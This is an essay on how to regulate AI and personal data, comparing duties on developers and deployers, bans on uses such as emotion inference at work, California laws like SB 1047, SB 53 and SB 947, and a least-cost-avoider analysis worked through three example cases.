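Many privacy laws give extra protection to sensitive categories of data, such as health or religion. In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) calls this approach a dead end because the categories are arbitrary and have blurred edges, and ordinary data can often stand in for sensitive data. Many laws also count data as sensitive if someone can infer a sensitive fact from it. Machine learning can draw such inferences from most data, so nearly all data could count as sensitive, and most organisations would already be breaking the law.

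A recording of somebody asking an insurer about a policy doesn't look like health data until software estimates depression from it. A law based on categories of data must either treat every recorded call as a medical record or miss the ones that the insurer analyses. Solove would instead make protection proportionate to harm and risk. The insurer would face strict rules if it used the caller's voice to estimate depression, but few if it kept the recording to settle a dispute about what was said.

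Bambauer (2024) describes a similar framework, in which people are entitled to protection from misuse of their data that will foreseeably cause physical, economic or dignitary harm. The rival framework gives people control over their data, as if it were property. According to Bambauer, the conflict between the two has kept American lawmakers from acting.

Some people go further and would leave AI development largely free. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for putting most defences near the harm supports this view, although they also want developers to train refusals. On this view, restricting the hospital's research would delay treatment for patients, and an employer could still use somebody else's detector to reject applicants. Solove doesn't go that far, because he would also weigh the risks of collecting and transferring data. But his argument is about personal data, so restricting the transfer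 of an anonymous model would need a further justification.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum reply to Solove that lawmakers kept data categories through the alarm over computerised government records in the 1970s and 1980s and over digital state surveillance in the 2000s. They would keep the type of data as one factor, alongside who receives it and why. Both approaches would probably restrict the insurer. The difference matters more when harm is hard to measure, because a regulator can enforce a plain rule against employers collecting health data without estimating how much each applicant was harmed.

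### Regulating developers

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and tests. The danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can examine its workings, and whether the developer will hold it back if something looks wrong. A business that rents the model can do little about any of this.

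There are also only about five companies developing the most capable models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). A regulator could supervise them far more closely than it could supervise every employer that uses their products.

Several proposals would give these developers stronger duties. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require them to publish regular risk reports, pay for an independent review and secure their models against theft. Amodei also wants mandatory tests for risks related to cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reports that fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. In November, Amodei also proposed placing evaluators inside the companies and limiting how fast AI could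 be used to build better AI.

Amodei compares AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, which have binding safety rules because they can cause mass harm. The comparison also supports duties on users, since drivers need a licence even though manufacturers must build safe cars.

These proposals would do little for job applicants. A draft from Anthropic would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Kintsugi's depression detector would almost certainly fall below that threshold, however many employers misused it.

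Amodei also has a commercial interest in the rules, because a large developer can afford audits more easily than a new competitor can. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his ideas were poorly received outside Anthropic. But some of them have support in Congress. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.

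The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, which Anthropic wants to keep unless Congress passes something at least as rigorous. Depending on its wording, a national law about catastrophic risk could therefore remove state protections for people assessed by employers and insurers.

### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature had a similar argument in 2024, when it passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of large models, and companies supplying the computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harms such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction. It covered models trained with certain amounts of computing power and would have imposed a form of liability on their developers (Gluck, 2024).

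Start-ups, large technology companies and several Democratic members of Congress opposed SB 1047, according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He said it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, while smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and he worried that this would give the public a false sense of security.

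Newsom's objection is strong for the depression detector, which is tiny compared with a leading chatbot but can still deprive someone of a job. It is weaker for the harms the bill was meant to prevent. Someone who uses a chatbot to design a weapon at home has no workplace for a regulator to inspect and won't carry out an impact assessment. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that the veto meant companies building extremely powerful technology faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

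Newsom did agree with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors. A year later, he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Like SB 1047, it uses computing power to identify the models it covers, but its main requirements are lighter. Developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the law's first year. New York and Illinois have also passed laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

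In September 2026, Newsom signed two AI auditing laws. SB 813 sets criteria for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 requires the state to create a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A software trade group complained that California was creating its own regime before national and international standards had settled. OpenAI, which had resisted SB 1047, supported both laws and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. Such requirements would cover small models with dangerous capabilities, which would avoid one of the problems Newsom identified.

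Three weeks later, Newsom signed several laws about how organisations use AI. One of them, SB 947, forbids employers to rely solely on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). An employer that relies mainly on AI must have a human corroborate the result and must notify the worker (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). Newsom had vetoed an earlier version of SB 947 in 2025. Unions had asked him to sign eight AI bills, but he signed only some of them (Johnson, *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded*, 2026).

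California therefore regulates both the developers of the largest models and some of the organisations that use AI. But SB 947 covers discipline and dismissal, so it wouldn't help a job applicant rejected because of a depression score.

### Sharing duties by knowledge and control

Cobbe, Veale and Singh found that each company sees only part of an AI supply chain, which suggests giving each company the duties it has the knowledge and control to perform. For example, the developer would test the model and explain its limits, while the deployer would check how well the model works on its own applicants and handle their complaints.

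Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, gives a reason for these duties to continue after release. Most new AI laws rely on companies to assess risks in advance, and few provide much help after harm occurs. Yet even the people who build a model may not foresee some of its effects. A developer's tests are useful, but someone also has to notice new problems and repair the damage.

The Rite Aid case shows why the remedy has to fit the company's role. Rite Aid had to delete models derived from the data it had collected, but Lee notes that these may differ from the model in the system it had misused, which came from another company. Deletion might therefore have left the software that produced the false matches untouched.

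Sharing duties can waste effort. Ogbogu would require organisations that deploy large models to audit what the models can infer about people, such as their health or politics. If 200 businesses used the same model, they might all repeat the same audit. The developer could audit the model once and give them the results, leaving each business to test how it uses the model.

Companies that share duties can also blame each other. An employer might say it trusted the developer's tests, while the developer might reply that the employer chose the wrong threshold. A law could reduce this problem by assigning each task to a particular company. It could also let an injured person claim the full loss from either company and leave the two to divide the cost. Otherwise, a rejected applicant would have to work out how the system was built before knowing whom to sue.

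### Forbidding certain uses

A ban avoids much of this dispute. California's AB 1883 forbids employers to use workplace surveillance tools that use AI to infer employees' emotional state, except to ensure safety. Assembly member Isaac Bryan wrote the bill, and Newsom signed it in September. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's union federation, welcomed it and three other new laws as guardrails on AI at work. The EU similarly bans inferring emotions from voices and faces at work.

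The best argument for such bans is that better technology wouldn't remove the objection, since even a perfectly accurate detector would let an employer reject depressed applicants. A ban also protects workers from pressure to consent, and a regulator doesn't have to prove that a particular score caused someone to lose or be refused a job.

But small differences in wording can decide who gets protection. AB 1883 refers to employees, so it may not cover job applicants, and an employer might argue that depression is an illness rather than an emotional state. Legislators also have to identify a harmful use before they can ban it. If they write the ban too broadly, they may stop useful work, such as detecting distress in people who call a counselling service for help. Bans are therefore best for uses that legislators can define clearly and have little legitimate value.

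### Five tests

The table compares the four approaches by who can foresee and prevent the harm, who can pay for it, and what happens to people afterward.

| Test | Duties on deployers | Duties on developers | Shared duties | Ban on a use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can foresee the harm? | The deployer knows whom it will affect | The developer knows what the model can do | Each company covers what it knows | Legislators must foresee it |
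| Who can prevent it most cheaply? | The deployer, if few uses are risky | The developer, if one change makes many uses safer | Depends on the task | The deployer, by never starting |
| Whom can a regulator find and make pay? | Established companies, but rarely hidden users | Large developers, but rarely closed or foreign ones | Either company | The deployer, if the use comes to light |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Duties may come too late if not | Duties can apply before release | Duties apply before and after release | A ban helps only if people obey it |
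| Do affected persons get a remedy? | The deployer can reverse its decision | The developer can usually offer only money or a repair | Both kinds are possible | Only if the law also gives them a claim |

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, developed the idea behind the second test in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply pay for it. Economists and lawyers often call that party the least-cost avoider.

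In this invented example, a developer supplies a model to 200 deployers, 20 of which use it in risky ways that cause €10 million of harm. The developer could restrict the model for everyone, which would prevent 30% of the harm. This would cost €4.6 million, made up of €1 million for the technical work and €20,000 in lost benefits for each of the 180 harmless deployers. Alternatively, the 20 risky deployers could each spend €10,000 on checks that would prevent 60% of the harm.

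Now suppose the harm is €100 million and comes entirely from users who ignore their duties. The restriction still prevents 30% of it, but the checks prevent none because nobody carries them out.

| | Cost of prevention | Harm prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million of harm: developer restricts the model | €4.6 million | €3 million | €1.6 million loss |
| €10 million of harm: risky deployers make checks | €0.2 million | €6 million | €5.8 million gain |
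| €100 million of harm: developer restricts the model | €4.6 million | €30 million | €25.4 million gain |
| €100 million of harm: law demands checks, users ignore it | €0 | €0 | No gain |

When the deployers obey the law, the restriction is a poor choice because most of its cost falls on businesses that were doing no harm. It would be worthwhile only if total harm exceeded about €15.3 million. The restriction is the better choice when users ignore the law, even though it is expensive, because the cheap checks are then useless.

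A legislator might also want both measures, but whether to combine them depends on the amount of harm as well as who causes it. Suppose the harm is €100 million, but this time the deployers make the checks and prevent €60 million of it. If the restriction prevented 30% of the remaining €40 million, it would save another €12 million and cost €4.6 million. If the harm were only €10 million to begin with, the restriction would save just €1.2 million at the same rates, for a net loss of €3.4 million.

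The principle has two limits. A deployer that could prevent harm cheaply may have no reason to do so. An insurer that profits from refusing depressed applicants won't spend €10,000 on checks unless it has to pay for the harm or fears a penalty. Adding up costs also leaves out who bears them. A euro that an insurer saves counts the same as a euro that a rejected applicant loses, so whether the applicant gets a remedy is a separate, fifth test.

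### The voice model

The hospital can foresee that someone might misuse its depression detector, but the employer or insurer using the detector knows exactly whom it will score and why. The employer or insurer can also prevent the harm more easily, by not running the detector on applicants. If the hospital withheld the detector to prevent this, clinics would lose a useful tool.

Regulators will usually find the deployer more easily too. An insurer has a licence and money, while the detector's developer may have closed, as Kintsugi did. The insurer can also undo some of the harm by reopening an application or refunding an excessive premium. An employer can reconsider a rejected applicant, but only until it has given the job to someone else. The tests therefore support placing most duties on the deployer, including a duty to tell applicants about the score while the decision can still be corrected.

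For hiring, a ban is better still. The score doesn't measure how well someone will do a job, so the employer loses little by not using it, and applicants don't have to rely on the employer's self-assessment. The insurer's case is harder because illness may affect the cost of a policy. Legislators can use the five tests to identify who should prevent an unfair price, but they first have to decide whether insurers may charge people more for depression.

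The hospital should still have duties that only a developer can perform well. It should publish the detector's error rates, describe the people it was tested on and warn against uses for which it has no evidence. California now requires developers of clinical decision tools to make reasonable efforts to reduce foreseeable bias. That duty could help patients from groups that a detector assesses poorly, but it wouldn't stop an employer from using an unbiased detector to reject people.

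### A general-purpose assistant

A company might use the same assistant to write advertisements, summarise meetings and shortlist job candidates. Strict rules for the whole model would burden all three uses, as Newsom feared. But if the assistant tends to rate equally good candidates differently because of their names, the developer may be able to correct this for thousands of employers. Leaving each employer to discover the bias would be slow and expensive.

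The developer should therefore test for common failures, share the results and watch for misuse on its own servers. The employer should test the complete hiring process, because its instructions, job descriptions and candidates can create problems that didn't appear in the developer's tests. It should also give someone the authority to reverse a bad decision. Sharing duties suits this case because both companies are usually identifiable and can still change something after release.

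The division of duties should also depend on the deployer's size. A bank can hire specialists to check its shortlisting software, but a shop with ten employees probably can't. If a developer advertises its assistant to small employers as a hiring tool, the developer should do more of the testing. The shop should still tell applicants how it uses the assistant and consider their appeals, since neither requires technical expertise.

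An employer that secretly feeds medical information into the assistant should bear the main responsibility for the resulting harm. The developer often can't recognise this misuse from the request, and holding it liable for every such case would encourage it to make the assistant refuse doctors too. The developer should share responsibility if it saw clear signs of misuse and took no action.

### An openly released model with dangerous capabilities

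Suppose a developer is about to publish a model that could help somebody create a biological weapon. The developer can test for this capability but can't know who will download the model. A terrorist can foresee the harm and wants to cause it, so duties on users would do little to prevent an attack. After an attack, the police might not find the user, who would be unable to pay for the damage even if they did. Nobody could recall every copy of the model or compensate the people who had died.

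Here the tests strongly favour duties on the developer before release. The developer should have to test the model and delay publication if the danger is serious, and a public authority should be able to stop the release if the developer won't. In comments on one proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the government's evaluator couldn't block a model, and that developers could release it if the evaluation ran past a deadline. Such a rule could fail just because the evaluator was understaffed.

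The hardest objection is that a similar model may already be available from another country, in which case the restriction would prevent less harm and researchers would still lose a useful model. In the example with €100 million of harm, the restriction would still be worthwhile if it prevented more than 4.6% of the harm. For a possible catastrophe, even a small reduction in risk could justify a large cost, but a regulator should still ask how much the restriction would reduce the risk, given the dangers that already exist.

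The test results don't justify treating every open model the same way. Most can't help anyone cause a catastrophe, so their developers can publish them with little risk of irreversible harm. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would exempt these models more reliably than one based on computing power, and could also cover a small specialised model that is dangerous. But it would depend on tests that can find a dangerous capability before a malicious user does.

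Measures further along the chain can still help if they apply to companies that obey the law. Another law that Newsom signed in September 2026 requires gene synthesis companies to verify their customers and check the genetic material they send out. Someone with a dangerous model might need such a company to make the material, so these checks could stop an attack whichever model the person used.
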